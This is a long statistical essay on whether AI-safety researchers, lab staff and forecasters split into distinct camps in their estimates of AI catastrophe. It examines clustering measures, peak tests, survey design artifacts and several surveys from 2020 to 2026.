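An analyst can get a high CPC from any data by sorting people according to their answers. For example, estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100% contain no camps, but an analyst could still cut them into three equal slices labelled optimists, moderates and doomers. The variance of an even spread is the square of its length divided by 12, so each slice, being a third as long as the whole, has a ninth of the variance. The within-camp share is therefore 1/9, and the CPC is 8/9, or about 0.89. More slices raise the CPC further. With k equal slices it is 1 − 1/k², so five slices give 0.96. A single bell curve cut into three equal-sized groups gives about 0.79.

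This makes the log-odds result in the example much less impressive. Nine evenly spaced estimates, sorted into threes, have a CPC of 0.90, so a CPC of 0.91 would be almost no evidence of camps if somebody had formed the three camps by looking at the estimates. It is meaningful only if the analyst knew beforehand who belonged together. The small-sample correction does not correct for this circularity, because it allows for camps formed at random, not camps formed by sorting the estimates.

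It is easy to mistake arbitrary slices of a survey for schools of thought. Bramson and colleagues note that researchers often divide respondents into liberals and conservatives at the midpoint of a scale, regardless of where the peaks and valleys in the responses lie. Clustering algorithms can also impose arbitrary groups, though less visibly, because many of them choose groups to keep the variance within each one small.

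The published lists of AI camps also run some risk of defining camps by their members' estimates. Ngo's description of the MIRI group includes the belief that catastrophe is very likely, and Englander's doomer category is close to a probability range. A person whose estimate fell to 10% might no longer count as a doomer, and the remaining doomers would seem to agree as closely as before.

The remedy is to assign people to camps before looking at their estimates, using something like employer, co-authorship or the reasons they give for their views. Agreement within a camp can still be measured this way if people joined an organisation because they already agreed with its members, though that would change the explanation for their agreement.

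### Looking for peaks

Someone who has the answers but doesn't know who gave them can't compute a CPC without falling into this trap, and can only examine the shape of the whole distribution. If there are clusters, the answers should have more than one peak, with a valley in between. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the standard test for this, the dip test.

The analyst first plots a staircase showing, for each probability, the share of people who answered that much or less. If the distribution has one peak, the underlying curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The analyst then finds the curve of this shape that stays closest to the staircase. The largest vertical distance between the two is the dip. It can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the people give one answer and the other half give another.

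Samples from a distribution with one peak also have some dip by chance, so the analyst draws thousands of samples of the same size from an even spread and counts how many have a dip at least as large as the observed one. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the even spread because in large samples it is the single-peaked shape most easily mistaken for several peaks. In Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, a worked example with 63 observations has a dip of 0.0595. About 8.7% of samples of that size from an even spread have a dip at least that large, so he concludes that the evidence against a single peak is insufficient. The same dip in a much larger sample would be strong evidence. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) have proposed a rescaled version of the test so that researchers can compare surveys of different sizes.

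Some alternatives to the dip test handle lopsided data poorly. Freeman and Dale (2012) warn in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* that two popular ones can find a spurious second peak in distributions with a long tail. One of the two labelled nearly all their simulated distributions as two-peaked. Catastrophe estimates in percentage points often have such a tail, with most answers low and a few very high. The dip test is more robust to such tails, though it also has a large drawback.

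The dip test's drawback is that it is conservative. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, tried several tests on samples from ten distributions with only one peak. They set the tests to allow false alarms in up to 10% of samples, but with 1,000 observations per sample, the dip test raised a false alarm in fewer than 0.2%. A test that so rarely reports a second peak will also miss many real ones, especially when there is little data.

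Surveys of small research communities typically collect 40 to 60 answers, which are likely to reveal only very large splits. *critband* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper on software for counting peaks, reports results for a related test, which measures how much an analyst has to smooth the data before only one peak is left. With 60 invented answers, the test easily detected two groups whose centres were eight standard deviations apart. With 600, it missed two groups that were 2.5 standard deviations apart. If members of each camp typically differ from their own average by one unit of log-odds, eight standard deviations could separate camps centred on about 2% and 98%, and 2.5 could separate camps centred on about 22% and 78%.

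Tests for more than one peak can be close to useless in harder cases. In *Performance of Modality Tests on the Existence of Bimodality*, Shah, Akbar and Nawaz mixed a broad group with a much narrower one centred one standard deviation away. The mixture has two peaks, but with samples of 60, four tests, including the dip test, detected the second peak only 2.4% to 11.6% of the time. Picking one sample in twenty at random and declaring that it had a second peak would have a detection rate of 5%.

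Two camps can produce a single peak when their estimates are pooled. Shah and colleagues use a 1969 mathematical result implying that two bell-shaped groups with equal standard deviations form one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Suppose one organisation's estimates centre on 10% and another's on 40%, each with a standard deviation of one log-odds unit. The centres are 1.8 units apart, so the pooled estimates would have one peak, even in a survey of a million people. The CPC could detect the difference if the survey recorded where people worked.

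Failing to find separate peaks among 50 people is therefore very weak evidence against camps. Judging a chart by eye, without a test, can lead to the opposite mistake of seeing camps that don't exist. If 50 people are equally likely to give any answer from 0% to 100%, a chart with ten bars of equal width will average five people per bar. But on average, about one of the ten bars will contain two people or fewer, and it may look like a gap between camps.

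### Peaks made by round numbers and answer options

Rounding can make one wide spread look like separate camps, because people rarely answer 8% or 13%. Suppose 80 people hold beliefs spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and each reports the nearest of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Then 12 people report 1%, 18 report 5%, 30 report 10% and 20 report 20%. The largest group is at 10% only because the widest range of beliefs rounds to it, and the gaps on either side also come from rounding. Answers of 50% are also hard to interpret, because some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea.

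Rounding can mislead the dip test. Each heap is a vertical step in the staircase, and a single-peaked curve can have a vertical step only at its peak. The best such curve can therefore match one heap but must miss every other by at least half its height. In this example the second-largest heap holds a quarter of the answers, so the dip is at least 0.125. That is more than twice the value in Mächler's example, and the sample here is larger, so the test would confidently reject a single peak even though the beliefs have no peaks. To prevent this, an analyst can scatter the answers in each heap at random over the range of beliefs that round to it, or round the simulated comparison samples in the same way.

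Surveys that offer ranges to tick create another kind of false peak, because the first and last options cover everything beyond a certain point. Imagine a population whose estimates form one bell curve in log-odds, centred on 10%, with a standard deviation of five units. About two-thirds of these people would be somewhere between 0.07% and 94%, so they disagree enormously, but there is only one hump. If they had to tick a range, their answers would look like this:

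| Range | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 32% |
| 1–10% | 18% |
| 10–50% | 17% |
| 50–90% | 14% |
| Above 90% | 19% |

The chart's picture of opinion depends on the ranges offered as answers. It seems to show a sceptical camp and a doomer camp with few people in between, but the middle options each cover a bit more than two units of log-odds, while the outer two have no outer limit and include everyone in the tails.

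Fine-grained answers don't remove the problem entirely, because whoever draws the chart still has to decide how much to smooth it. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues show that the thicknesses of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872 have four peaks or seven, depending on the smoothing. Zhang and Wang found that a widely used automatic setting produced 772 peaks in 500 invented answers from two groups. Bramson and colleagues count peaks directly from survey charts and admit that a difference of a few responses can be enough to add a group.

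The number of peaks also depends on whether the chart uses percentage points or log-odds. A bell curve in log-odds centred on 50% has two peaks in percentage points whenever its standard deviation exceeds about 1.41 units, because the conversion crowds the estimates in the tails together near 0% and 100%. Estimates spread evenly over the percentage scale form a single peak in log-odds. A second peak that appears on only one scale is therefore weak evidence for separate camps.

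Changing the scale affects gaps less than peaks. If nobody answers between 30% and 90%, that stretch is empty on both scales, though its width relative to other gaps changes. But the survey has to let people type any number, because a single "10–50%" option would hide a gap between 15% and 45%.

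## Do safety researchers' pooled answers show separate peaks?

The most recent survey of safety researchers from many organisations took place in February 2026, shortly before the Summit on Existential Security, the small meeting whose guest list Ngo commented on. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with an interquartile range of 14% to 50% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

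In percentage points, people at the Summit agreed no more closely than AI researchers in general, even though they all work on existential risk or close to it. The standard deviation was 23 points among the AI researchers who answered a similar question from Grace and colleagues in 2023. The main difference was that the Summit group gave higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the AI researchers, and that median equals the lowest answer at the Summit. In log-odds, the Summit group probably agreed more closely than the researchers did, because it gave none of the zeros and tiny fractions that spread answers out on that scale.

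### A second peak or a long tail?

More attendees answered in the 20s than in any other ten-point band. The organisers also saw a "secondary cluster" at 50% and above, with nine people at 70% or more. If the cluster is real, it may be a pessimistic camp inside the safety field.

The numbers are very small, though. An upper quartile of 50% means that at least a quarter of respondents, about 15 people, answered 50% or more. That averages three people in each of the five bands from 50% to 99%, and the nine people who answered 70% or more also average three per band. A band expected to contain three people will by chance contain at most one, or at least five, nearly 40% of the time. Some of those who answered exactly 50% may also have meant that they had no idea.

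A single peak can produce a tail of about this size. A bell curve in log-odds with the same quartiles as the survey is centred on about 29%, has a standard deviation of 1.35 units, and would put about six of the 59 people at 70% or more. By chance, roughly one survey in ten would have nine or more people in that range. The excess of high answers is therefore a weak hint of a second peak. A formal test probably wouldn't settle the matter, because with about 60 answers such tests reliably detect only peaks that are very far apart.

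The curve fits less well at the bottom of the scale. It predicts about four answers below 5%, but the survey found none, which would happen by chance in only about one survey out of fifty. Some of the missing answers may have been rounded up to 5%. People who think the risk is 1% also have little reason to build a career on it, so they are unlikely to be invited to take the survey.

Even a real second peak might come from the wording of the question. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people who both expect AIs to run the world in a way that respects human values might therefore answer 80% and 10%, if only the first calls that disempowerment. The question also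 did not specify AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Differences over how soon powerful AI will arrive explain little of the spread in catastrophe estimates. The organisers asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected such AI sooner tended to give higher catastrophe estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Expected timing made more difference to spending priorities. Respondents who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, while the rest leaned substantially towards spending less. Researchers can therefore split over what to fund without a matching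 split in their catastrophe estimates.

### The dispute over who was invited

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the Summit risked being an echo chamber. He said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by some of the most central people in that group, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. He guessed that the group represents roughly 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

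One of the organisers disputed the part about the memos, saying that the team had recommended some at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. The organiser added that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any memos, but did not have full data on this. Even if the memos did influence people, they probably had more effect on answers about funding. Kulveit's complaint was about memos on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into that risk. The memos would affect catastrophe estimates less directly, although someone who had just read about a permanent dictatorship might be more willing to count it as disempowerment.

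The organiser conceded that the charge about selection was fair for an event about existential risk. Ngo replied that this missed Kulveit's point. Any such event will attract people worried about existential risk, but they belong to several schools of thought, and Kulveit was saying that the guest list favoured one of them. An attendee reckoned that about two and a half of the five further groups Ngo listed, MIRI among them, were decently represented.

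Ngo was more concerned about averaging. He thinks each group has only a few real thought leaders, so a poll of everyone at a meeting this size mixes their answers with those of much less influential people. He suggested that a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus view. He didn't know the guest list, but expected the Summit to do moderately well on this test. Inviting these critics would help bring out disagreements, but it would not make a survey representative, because their estimates may be unusual even within their own group.

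Leaving out whole camps can make a field look more united without changing the median. Suppose the Summit had left out two camps, 12 people at 95% and 12 at 1%, each about a fifth the size of the group that answered. Adding them to the 59 who answered would leave the median at 25%, because equal numbers join at either end, and would raise the mean only from 34% to 38%. But the standard deviation would rise from 24 to 33 points, and the chart would gain a tall bar at each end. Leaving out people in the middle makes a field look more divided, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

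The invitations are only one stage of selection. People who expect powerful AI to take a century seldom become leaders in AI safety, and many who worry about the harms of present-day AI call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend such a summit. The published figures also leave out attendees who did not agree to share their answers.

### An older survey with a lopsided menu

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett invited 135 researchers to take a survey, and 75 replied. Those invited came from a wider set of organisations, including academic centres, MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Most of the results appeared in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%.

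| Respondents | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| The same 75 | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% | 16% |
| 59 Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

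The mean is well above the median in every row. A single peak with a long upper tail would produce this pattern, and so would a large group of low estimates with a small, separate group of high ones, so the table can't show which is the case. It also can't show how much more worried safety researchers became between 2020 and 2026, because the two surveys drew on different people and asked about different events.

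The format of the 2020 survey probably affected its results as well. Respondents chose from a menu of options from 0.0001% to 100%, with 14 below 10% but only two above 90% (95% and 100%). Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee who ran a similar survey, argued that so many small options made low answers seem normal. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%.

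It was reasonable for the menu to offer closely spaced options at the bottom, but it didn't do the same at the top, so it could record small differences among sceptics but not among people close to certainty. Someone at 99% had to choose between 95%, which implies five times the chance of survival they believed in, and 100%, which implies none.

The researchers defined catastrophe broadly enough to include some cases in which humanity uses too little AI. One reader gave the example of a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer. Two people equally afraid of AI itself could have given different answers because only one thought of such cases.

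The survey also asked which kind of catastrophe was most likely, assuming that one happens. Respondents divided 100% among five scenarios and an "other" option. The scenarios were:

- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AIs that learn to seek influence and eventually push humans aside
- AIs that pursue goals that are easy to measure, so that people gradually lose some of their influence over the future
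- a war that AI makes possible or worse
- deliberate misuse of AI

The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents still disagreed strongly, since every option received 70% or more from at least one person. Answers were on average 9 to 18 points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal camps, each putting 100% on a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. The actual distances were between a third and two-thirds of that, but a wide scatter without any camps could produce the same figures.

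The correlations between scenarios are more informative. If the field were split between a school that fears AI takeover and one that fears human misuse, people who assigned a large share to one takeover scenario should have tended to assign large shares to the others too. The correlations were weak. This is only modest evidence against tight schools of thought, because the shares had to add up to 100%, which pushes correlations down, and respondents were not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

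### MIRI's absence from the pool

Of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey, one worked at MIRI. A single MIRI answer near 95% would look like an outlier, even if everyone at MIRI agreed with it.

Other studies have the same gap. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He approached some people at MIRI, but none was available, and nobody with similar views took part. He considered this especially unfortunate because many interviewees criticised MIRI. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through posts on two online forums. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company's report, does not list MIRI among the respondents' employers, although some respondents chose not to name theirs.

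MIRI is a small organisation, so even a survey that represents it fairly may include only a few of its members. A pooled survey is therefore a poor way to look for a MIRI peak. To find out whether MIRI's members agree, a researcher has to survey enough of them and record where they work.

The interviews show disagreement within the rest of the field. Seven interviewees at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. One of those two, Alex Turner, argued that language models have turned out to be good at understanding what people mean, whereas in the traditional story AIs take requests too literally. Nora Belrose put the chance of AI takeover at around 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Her takeover estimate would have been the lowest answer at the Summit, but her two estimates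 added together would have fallen just inside the range of answers there.

### Camps described without a distribution

Published descriptions of the field often make it sound more neatly divided than the surveys do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed evidence review, on whether people will lose control of AI within the next several years. Some experts consider this implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. These could be three clusters, but a one-sentence summary of evenly spread views would probably also mention low, middling and high estimates.

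*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and describes the two world views in Field's survey as "polarized camps", one with a low p(doom) and one with a high p(doom), although Field clustered beliefs, not people. The 2023 survey of AI researchers also fits badly with a division into optimists and pessimists. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide their probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and 64% gave some to both extremes. Many of those who thought bad outcomes likely also gave a high probability to good ones.

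Safety researchers' impressions of their field are not a reliable substitute for a survey. AE Studio asked alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about what the alignment community believes. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. But they guessed that the community expected artificial general intelligence within five years, when most respondents did not expect it that soon.

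## How closely do colleagues agree?

The most direct evidence on whether colleagues agree is a survey that Rob Bensinger ran in May 2021. It went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. Bensinger himself contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, and colleagues passed the survey on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy. The answers predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what these people believe now, but they show how far colleagues differed at the time.

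Bensinger asked how likely it is that the future's overall value will be drastically less than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He suggested comparing our world with one in which ten thousand top researchers had the equivalent of 200 years to work on safety before anyone built AGI. He then asked how likely the same loss is because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Some people gave very different answers to the two questions, including one who gave 20% and 90% because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

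On the second question, the answers differed by employer as follows.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| Open Philanthropy (4 people) | 35% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| Everyone who named no employer (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| All 44 | 40% | 30% |

### Five answers from MIRI

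The mean and median put limits on the five MIRI answers. The mean of 0.8 is probably exact, because Bensinger gave other means to three decimal places, so the five answers add up to 4.0. The median was 0.7, so the lowest three add up to at most 2.1 and the top two to at least 1.9, an average of 95% or more. The top two can't add up to more than 2.0, so the lowest three add up to at least 2.0. Since none of those three was above 0.7, none can have been below 60%.

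Three of the five people answered between 60% and 70%, and the other two were close to certain. All five thought a drastic loss more likely than not, unlike the typical respondent elsewhere. But if near certainty means 95% or more, at most two of the five were near certain.

The standard deviation of the five MIRI answers must lie between 12 and 17 percentage points, clearly less than the 23 points among AI researchers in 2023 or the 24 at the Summit on Existential Security. The MIRI answers look further apart in log-odds. Moving from 70% to 95% is a change of 2.1 units, while moving from 70% to 26%, the median at other named employers, is a change of 1.9. The middle MIRI respondent, at 70%, would therefore have needed at least as much evidence to reach the estimate of MIRI's two most pessimistic members as to reach that of the typical researcher at another organisation.

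Employer still mattered a lot. If the estimates from the 22 people at other named employers had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the CPC for MIRI against the rest would be about 0.53 on the percentage-point scale. Whether someone worked at MIRI would then account for roughly half of the variance in estimates. With 27 people in two groups, chance alone would give a CPC of about 0.04.

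However, five people are a small part of MIRI. Seventeen of the recipients worked there, so the other twelve either didn't reply or didn't name their employer. The people who named no employer gave higher answers than those who named an employer other than MIRI, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too. Bensinger also warned that respondents might have known that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, and might have adjusted their answers accordingly.

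People familiar with the field had expected more agreement than Bensinger found. One reader who guessed the results in advance put MIRI's mean at about 50%. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than 10% to a claim close to his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group did so.

There seems to be no later poll of MIRI's staff. Yudkowsky and Soares now give figures of 95% or more, like the top two answers in 2021, but they are the organisation's founder and its president, so they may not be typical of the staff. The three people who answered between 60% and 70% may since have become more pessimistic, left MIRI, or kept the same estimate.

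### Spread at the other organisations

Open Philanthropy's four answers were 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%. Their standard deviation is 18 points, slightly more than the largest possible value for MIRI. These four people worked for the same funder and presumably read much of the same research, yet the lowest estimate was about a sixth of the next lowest.

Staff at FHI may have agreed more closely. Four answered about 10% to both questions and a fifth answered 10% and 15%, although a sixth answered 20% and 40%. This is weak evidence of close agreement, because Bensinger mentioned most of these answers in his note only because they overlapped on his chart. He would not have mentioned anyone at FHI whose view was unusual enough to have its own point.

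At OpenAI, the mean was lower than the median, so some people must have been well below 26%. The lower half of the answers must have averaged at most about 15%. The contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a Slack channel of 85 people and asked only those who matched Bensinger's description to reply, so respondents selected themselves both by deciding that they qualified and by choosing to answer. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer.

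Some of the spread within organisations may come from respondents interpreting the question differently. One respondent answered 50% but said that on the most plausible narrow reading their answer would be more like 15%. Another answered 96%, counting cases where developers didn't care what their AI did, and would have said 85% without them. These changes of interpretation shift the answers by 1.7 and 1.4 units in log-odds, so two colleagues with identical beliefs could easily have differed by nearly as much as the typical MIRI answer differs from the typical answer elsewhere.

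### Conjecture's staff

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded by Connor Leahy, polled its employees in April 2023, and 23 responded. It asked them for the probability of human extinction from AI that gets out of human control, and then from AI in general, including deliberate misuse. One person rejected the premise, and two others answered only one of the questions.

| Cause of extinction | Median | Mean |
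|---|---|---|
| AI out of human control | 70% | 59% |
| AI in general, including misuse | 80% | 71% |

The means are lower than the medians because a minority of employees gave much lower answers than their colleagues. Half the answers to the first question were 70% or more, so the upper half averaged at least 70%. The overall mean was 59%, so the lower half must have averaged 48% or less. The most common answers were between 60% and 80%, and some of these were probably in the lower half. For example, if 22 people answered and five of the lower eleven said 65%, the other six averaged at most 34%.

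The median answer was 70% at both MIRI and Conjecture, but two people near certainty raised MIRI's mean, while people who thought extinction much less likely lowered Conjecture's. The matching medians mean little by themselves because Conjecture asked only about extinction, a much narrower event than the drastic loss Bensinger asked about.

Leahy, the company's founder, reportedly put his own estimate at about 90%, so treating his number as the company's view would overstate how worried his employees were. A company set up to prevent an AI catastrophe will tend to hire people who fear one, so the high median is unsurprising. The low answers are more informative because they came from people who had joined the company and presumably heard the case for alarm every week.

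Conjecture also asked when AGI would arrive, and 18 employees answered. Most of their median guesses were either 2030 or 2035. Conjecture called this somewhat bimodal, but both are round years, and the survey form showed a public forecast close to one of them. Employees disagreed more about how late AGI might come, and the year by which they were 75% confident it would exist ranged from 2029 to 2300.

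### What DeepMind's alignment team thought of the case for doom

In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with 43 arguments Yudkowsky had published for expecting AI to kill everyone. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists their ratings, on a scale from agree to disagree, and their comments, but gives no probabilities.

The team mostly accepted nine arguments, including the claims that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over and that human weaknesses make a powerful AI hard to contain. It mostly rejected four, including the claim that survival depends on a "pivotal act", in which a few people use an AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The team was split on 16 arguments, more than a third of the list. Its members disagreed about whether countries or companies could cooperate to avoid building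 AGI, whether weaker AIs could do enough to make the world safe, and whether a powerful AI would think in concepts alien to people.

Team members often accepted a claim as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, so two colleagues can accept the same premises and still give very different catastrophe estimates. For instance, one person mostly agreed that some problems appear only in dangerous settings but thought researchers could still usefully study them in safe ones. The team concluded that it should have collected two ratings, one for the claim and one for what it implies.

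The results can't show whether the team contained factions, because the ratings in each row of the table are ordered from agree to disagree, and a single column may mix different people's views. The same four people might have sided with Yudkowsky on all 16 disputed arguments, which would suggest two camps inside one team, or everyone might have sided with him on some and against him on others.

Around that time, a member of the team placed the team in a p(doom) band of 10–50% and counted 20 to 25 full-time staff in alignment work. The band is a judgement about the group, not a poll, and it is wide, at 2.2 log-odds units. A year later, the survey's organiser had not repeated the survey but thought the pattern of ratings probably still held, perhaps with a little more disagreement with Yudkowsky. The organiser had hoped that other groups would use the same survey, but apparently none did.

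### Anthropic and OpenAI: many warnings, few numbers

The evidence on staff at today's leading labs is very limited. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a poll of its employees' catastrophe estimates. That leaves the few OpenAI answers from 2021, some public statements, and what employees have told journalists.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that his colleagues' views on the difficulty of alignment ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic, and that on average they considered every level of difficulty, from easy to impossible, roughly equally likely. That average would be the same if every employee were completely unsure, or if each were certain of one level of difficulty, with equal numbers of employees at every level. The wide range Olah described rules out the first case, but still allows for many different degrees of disagreement.

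More staff spoke publicly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Another researcher said Hubinger's estimate had been 80% a few years earlier, apparently for doom in general. These figures don't conflict, since "more than 10%" is only a lower limit and covers a narrower event.

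Amodei's 25% for things going very badly is equally hard to compare with Hubinger's figure. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave it when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. His estimate for the event Hubinger considered would be 10% if he thinks two-fifths of those outcomes involve extinction within ten years, and about 25% if he thinks nearly all do. Even identical numbers might be weak evidence of agreement, because a 10% estimate inside a lab can be, as Axios put it, shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

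Most of the others who spoke up gave no number. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He had rejected the standard story of AI takeover in an interview a few years earlier, and his post doesn't establish that he has changed his mind, because it describes what other people believe.

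These posts are a poor sample of lab staff. They are replies to a resignation that drew millions of readers, and Zeteo was looking for people who agreed with it. An employee who put the risk at 1% had little reason to join in. The word "could" also leaves their estimates unclear, because people who put the risk at 2% and at 80% can both truthfully say that AI could kill everyone.

These employees do seem to share the belief that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Hubinger and Wang both said there is no adequate plan. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026). As at DeepMind in 2022, people who share this belief can still disagree about how likely someone is to find a solution in time.

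Marks also made a rare claim about differences within a lab, saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). If so, estimates vary with rank, and senior researchers' public statements make the staff as a whole look more worried than it is. Coxon's account suggests the opposite bias. He says executives and senior researchers play down their private fears in the press, though neither he nor Marks gave figures.

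Other employees doubt that their leaders are so worried. In November 2026, several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Both could be right, since Marks may have meant senior researchers and these employees may have meant management.

Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models. This is good evidence of serious concern and of disagreement about what to do, but Mills reports no probabilities. Someone might refuse to release a model because it could help criminals attack a power grid, and still estimate the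 chance of extinction at 1%. We also don't know what share of employees agree, because "many" is vague and the share can't be worked out from these sources.

A much larger number of employees signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for pacing AI development. The signatories included more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, among them co-founders of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Yet Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so even if every signatory worked there, they would make up only about a fifth of its staff. People who didn't sign may have been unworried, afraid for their jobs, or unaware of the letter. People can also support the same policy for different reasons and with very different estimates of the risk.

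Anthropic's growth makes it harder to treat the company as one camp. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Former employees told her that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. Catastrophe estimates across the company have therefore probably become more varied, though nobody has published measurements. The spread of estimates within its safety teams could be unchanged, so a poll would need to record people's team as well as their company.

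Anthropic has shown that it can survey its researchers on difficult questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an internal survey of 16 Anthropic staff members about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to judge the model's capability, and therefore its risk. The survey did not cover the likelihood of a catastrophe.

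## Do sceptics and forecasters agree with one another?

AI-risk sceptics supposedly agree that the risk is below a few percent, but nobody seems to have surveyed them as a group. The 2023 sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* aren't a representative sample, because the organisers chose them for disagreeing with worried experts. Superforecasters are a fairer test because they earn the title mostly on questions about politics and economics, regardless of their views on AI. The typical superforecaster still puts the risk of extinction from AI below 1%.

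### The 2022 tournament

The best data on superforecasters come from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers put experts and superforecasters together so that each group could try to persuade the other.

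The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. The rewards for predicting other participants' answers, known as reciprocal scoring, applied to questions about dates after 2030 and gave anyone who wanted to win a reason to study the other side's thinking. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates for human extinction caused by AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
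|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' median | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Part of this gap is about timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. Their medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, which differ by little more than a factor of two.

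The experts' median also depends on who joined and who stayed. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

### Eleven orders of magnitude

The institute published the individual answers, which vary far more than one would guess from the medians. Among the superforecasters' nonzero estimates for 2100, the highest is about 100 billion times the lowest. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, at least one superforecaster must have put the risk at about one in 100 billion or less.

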